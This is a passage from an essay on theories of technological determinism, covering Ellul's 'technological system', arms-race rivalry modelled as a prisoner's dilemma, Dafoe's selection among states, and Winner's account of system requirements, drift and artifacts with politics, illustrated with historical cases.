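Another of Ellul's defences is less convincing. He wrote that when technicians pose a problem and others solve it, their role and training determine them so completely that they are "just simple mouthpieces". This means that different people in the same jobs would have done the same thing, a claim that would need evidence about people in those jobs. Winner's suspicion that Ellul assumed from the outset that humans are insignificant seems fair here.

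### A system without feedback

*The Technological System* mainly adds the idea that technologies form a system. Ellul thought that railways, power supply, telephones and factories had become so dependent on one another, especially through computers, that nobody could redesign one of them from scratch. He therefore thought it useless to ask whether television or the car, taken by itself, is harmful.

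Ellul also thought that this system lacked feedback, by which he meant a mechanism that detects a bad result and corrects it at the source. A thermostat does this when it turns off the boiler in a hot room. Opening a window cools the room but leaves the boiler running. In his view, technical society responds only in the second way, adding filters, social services and entertainment to make up for the damage while carrying on as before.

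His example was French housing. In his account, builders had used the cheapest technical standards, and everyone could see that the results were socially disastrous. Yet the same kind of housing had gone up for twenty years because it was impossible to go back to the beginning. But in 1973, four years before his book came out, Olivier Guichard, the minister responsible for housing, had issued a circular to stop the building of further large estates. This corrected the problem at its source, though slowly, and people still had to live in the existing blocks.

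Ellul left room for intervention from outside the technical system. The damage shows up in family life or in the character of a town, where technicians aren't measuring, so somebody has to notice it and take the information back to the point where decisions begin. He thought computers could help collect the data, but only people could make the connection. He then called this kind of intervention "perfectly unacceptable" because it runs counter to autonomy. If the system has no intentions, however, only the people who run it can find an intervention unacceptable, and other people may persuade or outvote them.

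### What is left of freedom

Ellul insisted he had never called people robots. He argued that they choose all the time, but only among things the system offers. He wrote that a person with only rice to eat can be free, while a diner with a thousand dishes to choose from can be utterly alienated. Consumers decide which car to buy but have no say in the investments that determine what factories make. He complained that nobody gets to choose between more electricity and fewer atomic risks. Austrian voters got a very similar choice in 1978, in a referendum on a finished nuclear power station.

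Ellul's more fundamental reason for pessimism was that people who have grown up, studied and worked among techniques have no standpoint from which to judge them. Taken literally, this sociological claim would have prevented him from writing his own critique. His theology supplies the missing standpoint, because he held that God is outside every human system and that a believer can therefore look at technique without accepting its standards. In his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he listed three things that could upset his forecast: a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people becoming aware of the threat and asserting their freedom. He described freedom as something people have to keep winning, and thought they were most enslaved when they felt comfortably free.

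Ellul leaves readers who do not share his faith with only awareness. By 1977 he thought that challenging the cycle of problems and technical solutions would take "a peak of collective spiritual independence", but he did not say how a society might reach one.

Ellul's later writing puts more weight on refusal. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul* (2023) quotes a passage from *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988) in which he rejects the idea that politics is the only way to act. He recommends conscientious objection, and extends it from military service to "all the demands and obligations imposed by our society". This assumes that individuals can still refuse, though the 1977 book had made it very hard to see how they could. But the consequences of conscientious objection fall mostly on the objector, whereas a government that refuses to build a weapon its neighbour is building takes a risk for everyone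 who lives there.

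## How rivalry between states enforces technique

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argued that anyone who faces a technically equipped opponent, whether a person, a party or a state, is under pressure to adopt the same means. Those who keep to traditional, moral or personal means lose, because they are competing with a power "against which there is no efficacious defense". Those who adopt technique can win, but only by submitting to it permanently. Ellul concluded that neither group has any real freedom of choice.

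The dilemma requires only a rival whose method wins and some reason the two sides can't agree not to use it. Unlike automatism, it doesn't require a single best way of doing things. A general may think cavalry is better and still need tanks if the enemy has them.

### Lenin, the German army and propaganda

Ellul's political example is Lenin, who he thought had turned politics into a method. Earlier politicians depended on talent and luck. Lenin's method let even mediocre politicians follow a coherent line and avoid disasters, which put opponents who relied on flair at a disadvantage.

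Chinese politics in the 1920s fits this pattern well. Sun Yat-sen's nationalist party had repeatedly lost to provincial warlords, and in 1923 he brought in a Soviet adviser, Mikhail Borodin, to help rebuild it on Leninist lines. By 1928 the party had turned on its Communist allies and nominally governed most of China. Leninist organization helped the British Communists much less. They won two seats in the 1945 general election, while Labour, which relied on trade unions and ordinary local branches, won 393. Leninist organization seems to have been most useful where armed force decided who governed.

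The German army's victory over France in 1940 is stronger evidence. France had more tanks than Germany, but the Germans had concentrated theirs in armoured divisions, given them radios and trained them to work with aircraft. France fell in six weeks. Germany's advantage lay mostly in organization, which Ellul counted as technique. Germany's remaining enemies built up armoured forces of their own.

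Ellul followed Serge Tchakotin, a Russian biologist who had helped run the German socialists' campaigns against the Nazis in 1932, in thinking that only propaganda could defeat propaganda. Both men thought it useless to answer it with education, culture or religion. But governments have also responded by blocking propaganda, as Germany did in September 1939 when it made listening to foreign broadcasts a crime.

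Ellul could say that a ban enforced by an efficient police force is also a technique, and so are the guerrilla methods with which the Vietnamese Communists outlasted an American army that had far more machines. But both answers again rely on his very broad definition of technique. To make the claim testable, he would have to describe the winning method before the contest, as he could have done with the armoured division.

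### How the state took over private techniques

Ellul devoted a long chapter of the book to the state. Governments had always had their own techniques for raising taxes, keeping order, judging cases and fighting wars. In the nineteenth century private people developed many more, and they usually did it better than officials because they stood to profit. The state then took over much of what they had built.

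Ellul gave two main reasons for this. Some techniques, such as railways and radio, came to affect the whole population, so governments could hardly avoid getting involved. Others became too expensive for private owners. France, where he was writing, had brought its railways under state control in 1938 and nationalized electricity and gas in 1946. Neither reason involves rivalry between states.

Technicians came with the techniques. According to Ellul, a technician sees the state as an enterprise that provides services and ought to run well, not as something sacred or the expression of the people's will. Elected politicians depend on technicians for advice they can't check. Ellul thought that once the experts have done their work, there is generally only one reasonable solution left, and a politician who chooses another does so at his own risk.

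In October 1949 the scientists on the General Advisory Committee, which advised the United States Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Other physicists, among them Edward Teller, pressed for one. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build such a bomb. By one account, when they said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice. The possibility of a Soviet bomb thus settled a question on which the experts were divided.

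### Constitutions, doctrines and the last brakes

Ellul also argued that political doctrines no longer guide what governments do. In his view, officials do what their techniques require and use doctrine to justify it afterwards. He claimed that even a firmly liberal and democratic state cannot avoid becoming totalitarian. By this he meant that it would come to organize every part of its citizens' lives, which it could do without cruelty.

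In *L'illusion politique* ("The Political Illusion"), Ellul (1965) wrote that the American state of 1960 was more like the Soviet state than like the American state of 1910. The American constitution had changed little over those fifty years, and he thought the legal differences between the two countries mattered little compared with the general growth of the state. Socialism had not altered that growth either. Ellul noted that Lenin had admitted near the end of his life that the rise of the Soviet state surprised and worried him.

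The first half of the comparison is easy to support, since federal spending rose from about 2% of American output in 1910 to about 17% in 1960. But the Soviet state owned nearly all of the country's industry, and its citizens had no means of replacing their leaders. In the United States, the Republicans lost the presidency in November 1960 by about 113,000 votes out of nearly 69 million, and they handed it over two months later. Ellul could answer that the new president inherited the same departments and missiles. That is a reason to doubt how much an election changes, but it doesn't make the two states alike.

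The chapter's last argument is about what could still hold technique back. *Technique and Control* describes how, in Ellul's account, much still restrained it in the eighteenth century. The Church judged new methods by religious standards, while guilds forbade their members to use some innovations and kept others secret. Family and village ties gave people a security they were slow to risk. In France the revolutionary government abolished the guilds in 1791. Governments then became the main outside check on private inventors and manufacturers, through laws on matters such as working hours and dangerous goods.

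Ellul thought this check disappears once the state runs the techniques itself. A ministry that builds power stations wants them to succeed, so it can't be relied on to restrain its engineers. Public opinion won't restrain them either, because most people favour technical progress.

A theory that the state removes every brake on technology has to account for the fact that a state contains many bodies with different aims. In 1971 an American federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh the environmental effects of the reactors it licensed, and the ruling held up new licences for more than a year. Ellul had anticipated this sort of reply, complaining that people could no longer imagine any limit on political power except another part of the same power. An independent church or guild might well be a firmer obstacle than a court, whose judges the government appoints, but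 the court did delay the licences.

### Competition and belief in efficiency

Throughout his writing on the state, Ellul gives two reasons why governments adopt techniques. Their rivals would otherwise defeat them, and their officials and citizens think that efficient methods are right. A treaty could relieve the pressure of competition, but it would not change a belief that both sides share.

According to *Technique and Control*, Jacques Ellul's account of how technique first took hold in Europe begins with a change of attitude in the eighteenth century. He then lists the conditions that let it spread: a long accumulation of technical experience, a growing population, an economy both stable and flexible, and a society whose old customs were weakening. Capitalists favoured technique because it made them rich, and the state favoured it because it increased the state's power. Many workers and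 peasants opposed it at first.

People seek wealth and power partly to keep up with rivals. A mill owner with old looms loses customers to one with new looms, and a king with old cannon may lose a province. But people can also want wealth or power when no one threatens them, and Ellul's account doesn't separate that desire from the pressure of competition.

*L'illusion politique* relies almost wholly on belief. Ellul listed only domestic causes for ordinary people's deep involvement in politics: democratic doctrine, larger populations, faster communications, schooling and the state's own need for public approval. He thought that people's inner agreement mattered as much as the growth of the state itself. He wrote that most of his contemporaries considered a company, a university or a charity out of date if it wished to stay independent of the state.

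The size of the American armed forces, by contrast, depended on whether the country faced a rival. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and about 1.6 million in 1947. The number fell because the country's enemies had surrendered, not because Americans had lost their faith in efficiency. It rose above three million again after the Korean War began in 1950. The fall after 1945 counts against Ellul's claim that whoever adopts a technique in order to win has submitted to it for good.

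Competition can also explain some changes that look purely domestic. The United States used warships to force Japan to open its ports in 1854. The government that took power there in 1868 introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, followed by conscription and a new land tax in 1873. Japan's leaders had seen what the European powers had done to China, and they wanted educated soldiers and a reliable income to pay them.

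Ellul did not think technique depended on rivalry. At the end of *The Technological Society*, he suggested that the only solution to the difficulties technique caused was a worldwide dictatorship that would give it full scope. Such a state would have no foreign rivals, so the pressure to adopt new techniques should weaken if competition were its main cause, yet Ellul expected the opposite.

The dilemma is his most persuasive argument, but it supports only part of his case. It applies to weapons, military organization, and whatever schools and taxes a country needs to sustain them. It doesn't explain why French officials cut down roadside trees so that cars could go faster, since leaving the trees up gave no foreign power an advantage. To explain cases like that, he had to appeal to the belief in efficiency, which varies between societies and is open to argument.

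### Two states and one technique

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, can each adopt a new weapon or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a result worth 3. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both adopt, each gets 2, because they are as evenly matched as before but have paid for the weapons. In the table, A's result comes first.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
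| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A does better to adopt, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B adopts, A still does better to adopt, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead both governments to adopt the weapon even if neither admires it and both understand the situation.

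Ellul's dilemma covers only the right-hand column, where the rival has already adopted the technique. There a state gets 1 if it abstains and 2 if it submits, so it loses 1 by abstaining. Ellul left out the outcome in which nobody adopts. He also assumed that winning is worth more than staying free of technique, and a pacifist might put different numbers in the table.

Now suppose that other countries agree to punish whichever state adopts first, and that their sanctions cut its result from 4 to 2.5.

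| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A adopts | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A now gets 3 by abstaining and 2.5 by adopting, so it does better to abstain. Mutual abstention has become stable, because neither side gains by adopting the weapon alone. But mutual adoption is stable too. A state whose rival has the weapon still gets 2 by adopting and only 1 by abstaining, since the sanctions do not make abstaining alone any less harmful.

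Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B abstaining. On average, abstaining is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and adopting is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Abstaining is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. So even with the sanctions in place, two governments that both prefer peace will arm if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to abstain.

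Inspection can encourage restraint more than sanctions do. Suppose there are no sanctions, but each side can detect the other's programme and catch up after a quarter of the period. The state that starts first gets 4 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5. The state that held back gets 1 for a quarter of the time and then 2, an average of 1.75. Abstaining at the start is now worth 1.75 + 1.25*p*, and adopting is still worth 2 + 0.5*p*. A does better to abstain if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do so, because A loses much less if it is wrong.

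Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In their own statement, attached to the committee's report, they proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the Americans could probably detect another country's test and could retaliate with their existing atomic bombs. Truman asked only whether the Russians could build the bomb.

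He may still have been right to go ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity and carried on regardless. If so, *p* was close to zero, and neither sanctions nor inspection would have been enough.

### Selection among states

The governments in the two-state example look ahead and calculate, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that competition can also act on governments that do neither. He thought that scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" dismissively, and that the view deserved more serious consideration. He believed it lacked a mechanism connecting individuals' choices to the broad direction of history, and he proposed one that he called military-economic adaptationism.

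The mechanism resembles natural selection. States differ in their weapons, their industries and how they organize both, and some combinations produce more wealth and military power than others. States that have these combinations win wars and gain trade, and other governments copy them. Others lose territory or influence, or reform for fear of losing them. Over time the successful combinations become more common, even if nobody intended that result.

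Selection among states can spread a technique even if no government changes its policy. Suppose that states which reject the technique produce 90% of the world's output and grow by 2% a year, while states which use it produce 10% and grow by 3%. The two groups will produce equal output after about 225 years, or after about 76 if the users grow by 5% a year. The states that reject the technique do so freely throughout, but their share of the world's output keeps shrinking.

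Dafoe used this argument to reconcile two schools that had seemed to contradict each other. Historians who study one invention usually find people arguing over it and several designs that could have won, as with the early bicycle, while writers who survey centuries and continents find societies becoming alike. Dafoe held that both can be right because they study different scales. A small group has a good deal of freedom over a few years, but the world has much less over a few centuries.

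The Amish, who don't own cars, are a small-scale example. The United States Army defends them, so they don't have to keep up with military rivals, but they still have to compete to sell their milk. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated tanks, the Amish of Lancaster County had to accept them to stay in the market, but they chose to cool the tanks with diesel engines to stay off the public electricity grid.

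Scale is the theory's main condition, but it also requires competition severe enough that failure has consequences, a technique that makes a noticeable difference to wealth or power, and rivals that cannot bind one another to an agreement. The economist Robert Heilbroner had set a similar limit in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought that technological determinism belonged mainly to a period in which capitalism had set technical change loose and societies had not yet built the institutions to guide it.

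Dafoe treated his theory of competition between states as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which anything that favours some arrangements over others can do the selecting. Riders' preferences, for example, selected among bicycle designs. Where such preferences decide the outcome, the historians of particular inventions have the better explanation.

The theory is circular and explains nothing if the only evidence that a technique was "fit" is that the states using it survived. A defender can avoid this by measuring output or firepower first and then checking which states did well, but some results will count against the theory, as in the Vietnam War, which the United States lost despite its superior firepower.

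The theory also does little to explain which technique is adopted when several would work. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which were developed under extreme pressure from rivalry. He found that missiles became more accurate because engineers, military services and politicians worked for accuracy against others who saw less need for it, not through any natural course of development. Rivalry between the superpowers made it very likely that both would have long-range missiles, but it left open much about what the missiles would be like and which targets they could destroy.

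Selection by conquest has also weakened. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states often disappeared by violence before 1945 but have very rarely done so since. A badly organized state can now last for decades. Its government may still copy richer countries because it wants their wealth, but it has more time to decide and can reject more of their techniques.

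Governments can also change what competition rewards. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries signed a treaty to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither France nor West Germany could secretly prepare for another war. A defender of Dafoe would point out that the Soviet army was stationed in East Germany at the time, so the larger rivalry with the Soviet Union may have ended the one between France and Germany. Even so, for more than seventy years neither country has had to match the other's weapons.

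## How working systems impose their own requirements

A country with no rivals would still have to keep its power stations running once its people depended on electricity. Winner gave a full account of this kind of pressure, which comes from technologies that people already use and want to keep. He began with the ordinary fact that anyone who adopts a tool must also supply whatever it needs to work.

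### Means to the means

Winner used the term "technological imperative" for the requirements that a technology imposes in order to work. Instrumental requirements are the other devices, skills and organizations it needs to run. Economic requirements are the resources it uses up, such as fuel, materials, labour and information. A new technology can also make something scarce that nobody had thought of as a resource. Winner gave the example of human hearts, which were not in short supply until surgeons learned to transplant them.

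An electricity system can require things that its customers never asked for. Suppose that 11,000 households in a town buy electric lamps and cookers, and that each uses 2 kilowatts on a winter evening. The power company has to supply 22 megawatts at that moment, because it can't store much electricity. If its generators produce 10 megawatts each, it needs three of them, and a fourth in case one breaks down. It also needs transformers, cables and engineers on duty all night, and the engineers need somewhere to train. The generators burn coal, which requires a mine and a railway. The company borrows money over thirty years to pay for the generators, so its lenders want a forecast of how much electricity people will buy in thirty years' time. It also needs a law that lets it run cables across other people's land.

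The historian David Landes, whom Winner quotes, found a similar chain in the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed steam engines, which burned coal. Both the machines and the engines contained iron, and ironworks used more coal. Moving so much coal, iron and cloth required railways and steamships, which used still more iron and coal.

In Winner's view, these requirements also become a moral standard. When homes and hospitals run on electricity, anyone who questions the next power station seems malicious or mad. But such requirements rarely determine an exact amount. If a higher evening price led the households to delay a tenth of their use until later at night, the peak would fall to 19.8 megawatts, and two generators and a spare would be enough. So anyone who says the town "needs" a fourth generator is assuming what electricity should cost in the evening.

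People often meet a technology's requirements before it arrives. Governments that want to industrialize study countries that have already done so, and build the roads and schools that factories will need. The economist W. W. Rostow thought they would also have to change family life, replacing strong ties of kinship with more impersonal ways of judging people. Winner remarked that the effects then come before the cause. This happens because officials act on what they expect, and they can be wrong. Investors built a full-sized airport at Ciudad Real, in central Spain, which opened in 2008 and closed in 2012 because hardly any airlines came.

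### Why societies accept drift

An engineer could list a system's requirements in advance, but nobody plans what Winner called "drift," the larger changes that follow when people introduce many technologies, each for a narrow reason, and the results combine.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. They adopted the snowmobile for a good reason but did not choose the changes that followed. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought one to their district for fishing trips. The herders saw that with such machines they could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped staying with the animals through the winter. The reindeer went wild, and fewer calves were born, possibly because the chases strained the pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain the machines, and sold their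 animals. A community with few differences of wealth soon had clear winners and losers.

Drift is a problem for democratic politics because people can defend their interests only if they know what is threatening them. By the time the poorer herders had a grievance, they had already sold their reindeer. Reformers in the United States proposed forecasting the effects of new technologies and setting up groups to argue against them. Winner doubted that this would work, because he thought most people didn't really want the drift to stop.

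People who introduce a technology usually expect unforeseen benefits and accept that it will also do some harm. Winner wrote that unintended consequences are "not not intended", because the original plans seldom include anything to prevent them. Asking in advance what the computer would do to civilized life would have gone against how modern societies normally proceed. He called this way of proceeding a "voluntary determinism", in which people willingly follow a course that nobody has set.

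Winner overstated how little people want to know about a technology's effects beforehand. He complained that social scientists had suddenly begun to ask how television affected children after almost thirty years of it, but Hilde Himmelweit and her colleagues had published a large British study of the question in 1958. Americans also don't accept drift in medicines. Since 1938 manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, they have also had to show that it works. Supporters of a looser system could point to the cures that such rules delay, which is the argument about unplanned benefits that Winner described, but that argument didn't prevent the rules from being adopted.

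### When people fit their aims to their equipment

Reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to suit the available means, can begin with one person. Winner mentions speed-reading courses, whose pupils come to judge reading by how many words they take in per minute. Similarly, an official of the organization that ran the American college entrance tests said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the basic tests did not require it.

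Winner was more concerned with large systems, such as a national telephone network or an aircraft industry. Their parts depend on one another, so a failure in one place can stop work everywhere else. Managers therefore try to control whatever the system relies on, starting with suppliers and moving on to laws, customers and what the public wants. A change in any of these can ruin a plan that took ten years and a great deal of money. Managers thus end up trying to influence the public wishes that were supposed to guide them.

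Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner described how large firms buy up their suppliers, use their size to dictate prices and sign long contracts that settle sales years ahead. He thought only nostalgic or utopian people still expected the market to control such firms. General Motors, one of Galbraith's examples, sold about half of all new cars in the United States at the time. But by 2009, when it went bankrupt, its share had fallen to about a fifth, largely because of foreign competitors.

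Managers also try to influence the officials who regulate them. Winner cited the railway, oil and electricity companies, which came to dominate the commissions meant to supervise them. Standard Oil spent millions fighting laws against pollution. Winner thought public bodies were even better examples, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds American dams and waterways.

Like Ellul's road engineers, an organization that has done its job may look for more work to suit its staff and equipment. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to Mars and a new type of short-take-off aircraft. Winner wrote that the underlying argument for every project was that the team must not break up. Aircraft manufacturers likewise needed contracts for new bombers, whether or not the country needed the planes, and cities such as Seattle depended on the manufacturers. NASA got its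 shuttle. But its share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner, another of Winner's examples, in 1971.

Advertising shapes the public's needs. Winner refused to call the resulting needs false, because a man who says he must have an automatic garage door really does feel he needs one. He objected that the need isn't independent, since a company that could make such doors had helped create it. He accepted that people's needs have always depended on what their society could produce, but he argued that deliberate planning now played a larger part in shaping them.

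Finally, managers can justify growth by announcing a crisis. Winner wrote that if Congress lost interest in a kind of weapon, the Department of Defense could usually find evidence that the enemy was ahead in it. This worked best when the armed forces of two countries could each point to the other. Power companies did something similar with shortages, and some warned of an energy crisis while still advertising luxury electrical appliances. In each case the organization that announced the crisis also held most of the information about it, so better information can end such a crisis. In the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the United States was well ahead.

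Merchants influenced governments and customers long before there were electricity networks. Winner argued that technology adds size and interdependence, which give managers, whoever they are, both a stronger motive and more power to do so. He did not think that all large systems behave in these ways, but expected the behaviour to become more common as they spread. He suggested testing this by working out how much of the federal budget, or of consumer spending, followed each pattern, but he did not do it himself.

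### Governments and the systems they depend on

Ellul expected the state to join all large technical systems together and run them from the centre. Winner thought this unlikely, because a system large enough to influence its regulators can also resist a merger. In his account, these systems mostly control the state. Governments give railways, electricity utilities and oil companies the laws and money they ask for, because a breakdown would be a disaster.

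Winner used "technocracy" for any politics in which existing technologies set the agenda and largely determine the answers, whoever is in office. Such politics doesn't require rule by experts, because a member of Congress with no training in engineering can see that a district will lose jobs if a factory closes, and so can the voters.

One of Winner's illustrations fits his argument badly. In 1976 it emerged that the aircraft company Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. Winner observed that the two governments had debated buying its aircraft as if they were choosing freely. But a company has little reason to bribe people who have no choice, so the bribes suggest that the officials could have bought other aircraft and that Lockheed knew this.

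A harder test of his theory is whether new owners can run the same technology differently. Lenin thought they could. He wanted workers to control industry and wanted Russia to adopt electrification and Taylor's scientific management. He expected modern methods to make administration so simple that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take a turn at it. Winner argues that the division of labour became more elaborate instead, and that the Soviet Union raised production but failed to give workers control.

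Winner allowed that war, economic crisis and the character of the leaders also mattered. Lenin had also suppressed the opposition parties by the early 1920s, which would have weakened workers' control whatever machinery the factories used. Yugoslavia, another communist country, used much the same industrial equipment and let workers elect factory councils from 1950. Managers often kept the real power, which partly supports Winner's argument, but the equipment did not prevent the experiment.

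### Systems that nobody fully understands

Few people could design, build or repair most of the things they use every day. Specialists understand their own parts of a system and take the rest on trust. Winner argued that as knowledge grows, each person therefore understands a smaller share of it and in that sense becomes more ignorant. Electronics also hides many of the connections. Anyone could follow the paper that clerks used to pass from desk to desk, but a computer now does the same work out of sight.

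People also use complexity as a reason for more technology. In a discussion that opens *Modern Technology* (1980), an issue of the journal *Daedalus* by Baker, Brooks and colleagues, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that complexity was the main argument for putting computers everywhere. He distinguished complexity that people can understand, such as the street map of Manhattan, from incoherence, which he blamed on a lack of lasting values. He thought technical solutions were most tempting, and most dangerous, when the problem was incoherence.

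The political scientist Charles Lindblom didn't think anyone needed to understand the whole system. He argued that if officials make small changes, and every important interest has some agency to defend it, bargaining will correct most mistakes. Winner replied that this is Adam Smith's invisible hand again, and that nothing guarantees it will keep working as systems grow more complicated and change faster. Winner took his own examples from war, and Charles Perrow later developed a theory of accidents in such systems.

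In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, reported that American bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence officers had carefully counted the destroyed bridges and roads but had not worked out how the losses affected the enemy's ability or will to fight, which the bombing was meant to reduce. The institute's analysts then recommended an electronic barrier along the border, and expected that the Americans would have to keep improving it as the North Vietnamese found ways through.

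On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II tried to stop the German attack in the west after hearing that Britain might keep France neutral. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible. Moving one army corps took 140 trains, and planning the timetable had taken a year. Winner presents the mobilization as a machine that even an emperor could not stop, but he notes that the historian Barbara Tuchman found contrary evidence. A German general, Hermann von Staabs, later wrote a book to prove that the railways could have carried four of the seven western armies east within about two weeks. The Kaiser may therefore have had more control than he thought, but he gave way because he could not check what Moltke told him.

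Complexity also makes it hard to assign blame. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a small part of an enormous organization. His superiors could say that they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner concluded that large systems are "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". The excuse failed for Calley, whom a military court convicted of murder, but no one above him was convicted.

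Winner saw the same difficulty in computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had written that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so would not be fully responsible for the results. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as playing draughts well. Winner asked what would stop such a program from doing serious harm.

### Technology as a kind of law

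Winner thought Ellul came close to attributing a soul to technique. He suspected that people call technology "autonomous" when it has become too complicated for them to explain, much as they once used "soul" for whatever they could not explain about human beings. His own theory assumes only that people want to keep what they have and do what this takes, not that technology has an inner force.

Winner also disagreed with Ellul about how the process begins. In Ellul's account of automatism, nobody makes a real choice even when methods are new. Winner thought that people do choose at the start, though often without knowing what they are committing themselves to. This led him to compare technology to legislation. A road network, like a law, settles how people will live for a long time, and citizens could debate it in the same way. He thought that they mostly don't, and described them as sleepwalking.

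Some of his statements are hard to reconcile with this. He also wrote that whoever held power, whether capitalist or worker, would have to take roughly the same steps to maintain the existing systems. If that were strictly true, there would be little to debate once a system was running. The two views are consistent only if the pressure to maintain a system is strong but not overwhelming.

Winner developed the comparison in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Weizenbaum's remarks. Its most famous example is Robert Moses, who directed much of the public building in and around New York from the 1920s onwards. According to his biographer, Robert Caro, Moses had the bridges over the Long Island parkways made too low for buses. This would have kept poor and black people, who mostly used public transport, away from the beach at the end of the road. The story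 is weaker than it looks, because regulations already barred buses from the parkways and buses could reach the beach by other roads. Still, a legislature could repeal the regulations quickly, and the low bridges would then keep buses out until somebody paid to rebuild them.

The other cases in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" are better. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on casting machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who had organized a union. Ellul's rule that the most efficient method wins explains this only if breaking a union counts as efficiency.

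Nobody had such a motive for the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Lawyers for farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few large growers. They treated the machine much as Winner recommended, as a policy that the public had paid for and could dispute.

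In all these cases, people could have designed or used the technology differently. Winner then asked whether some technologies leave no such freedom, as Mumford implied when he divided technics into authoritarian and democratic kinds. He distinguished the strong claim that a technology requires a certain form of authority from the weaker claim that it only suits that form. He thought the strong claim held for the atomic bomb, because no state could safely keep one without a strict chain of command. Only the weaker claim holds for solar power, which suits small communities that want to run their own supply, though a large company can also build a huge array of panels in a desert.

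Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that industry in general requires authority. He told the anarchists that a cotton mill would need it even after a revolution, because the steam engine sets the hours and everyone has to keep to them. This is a good argument for common working hours, but it doesn't establish who should set them. Engels himself allowed that the workers might decide by majority vote. Many claims about what a technology requires confuse the need for coordination with a need for bosses.

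### Unplugging things in order to learn

Winner proposed experiments to find out which of a system's requirements are real. He called the method "epistemological Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, though he did not propose destroying any. A group of people would agree to give up the car, the telephone or television for a time, record what they missed, and then decide whether they wanted it back and on what terms. A school or factory could disconnect part of its organization in the same way. He thought the most important version was to leave a failing system unrepaired and see what people wanted in its place.

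In February 1975, a fire at a New York telephone exchange accidentally produced something like the experiment, cutting off about 170,000 telephones in lower Manhattan for around three weeks. Researchers who questioned residents afterwards found that most had felt isolated or uneasy, but many had also found life less hectic. The researchers could hardly have learned this from people whose telephones still worked.

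The method has two limits. Winner ruled out anything that would endanger people, so nobody could use it on a hospital's electricity or a city's water, the systems people can least do without. A short trial also makes giving up a technology look harder than it is. A family that gives up its car for a month bears the full inconvenience, because no shop will move closer and no company will start a bus service in that time.

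### What it costs to leave

The requirements of a working system make it expensive, but not impossible, to leave. Suppose a household spends £500 a year on heating and could spend £400 with another system, but changing over would cost £1,500. The change would take 15 years to pay for itself, and many people would not bother. If the old boiler has worn out and a new one of the same kind would cost £1,200, changing over costs only £300 more and pays for itself in three years. Every machine wears out, so the chance to leave cheaply recurs. This is why Winner's advice to think before repairing makes good sense.

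A single household can't replace the pipes in the street, though, so leaving a large system usually takes a joint decision. Britain made one in the 1960s, after natural gas was discovered under the North Sea. Households had cooked and heated with gas made mainly from coal, and the nationalized gas industry decided to switch them to natural gas. Natural gas burns differently, so fitters converted or replaced the appliances in about 13 million homes between 1967 and 1977, and the old gasworks closed.

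A defender of Winner could reply that Britain gave up only one source of gas and became more dependent on gas overall. The pipes stayed, and far more homes got central heating. That is true, and replacing part of a system is usually easier than giving up the whole. But since 2022 the government has offered grants to households in England and Wales that replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps, because many people would not pay the full cost of switching themselves.

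## How central power and material comfort secure consent

People stay with a large technical system partly because new boilers and pipes are expensive, but also because most of them have no wish to leave a system that keeps them warm and fed. In Lewis Mumford's account, rulers first forced people to serve such systems, and people now serve them mainly in return for a share of the goods.

### Two kinds of technics

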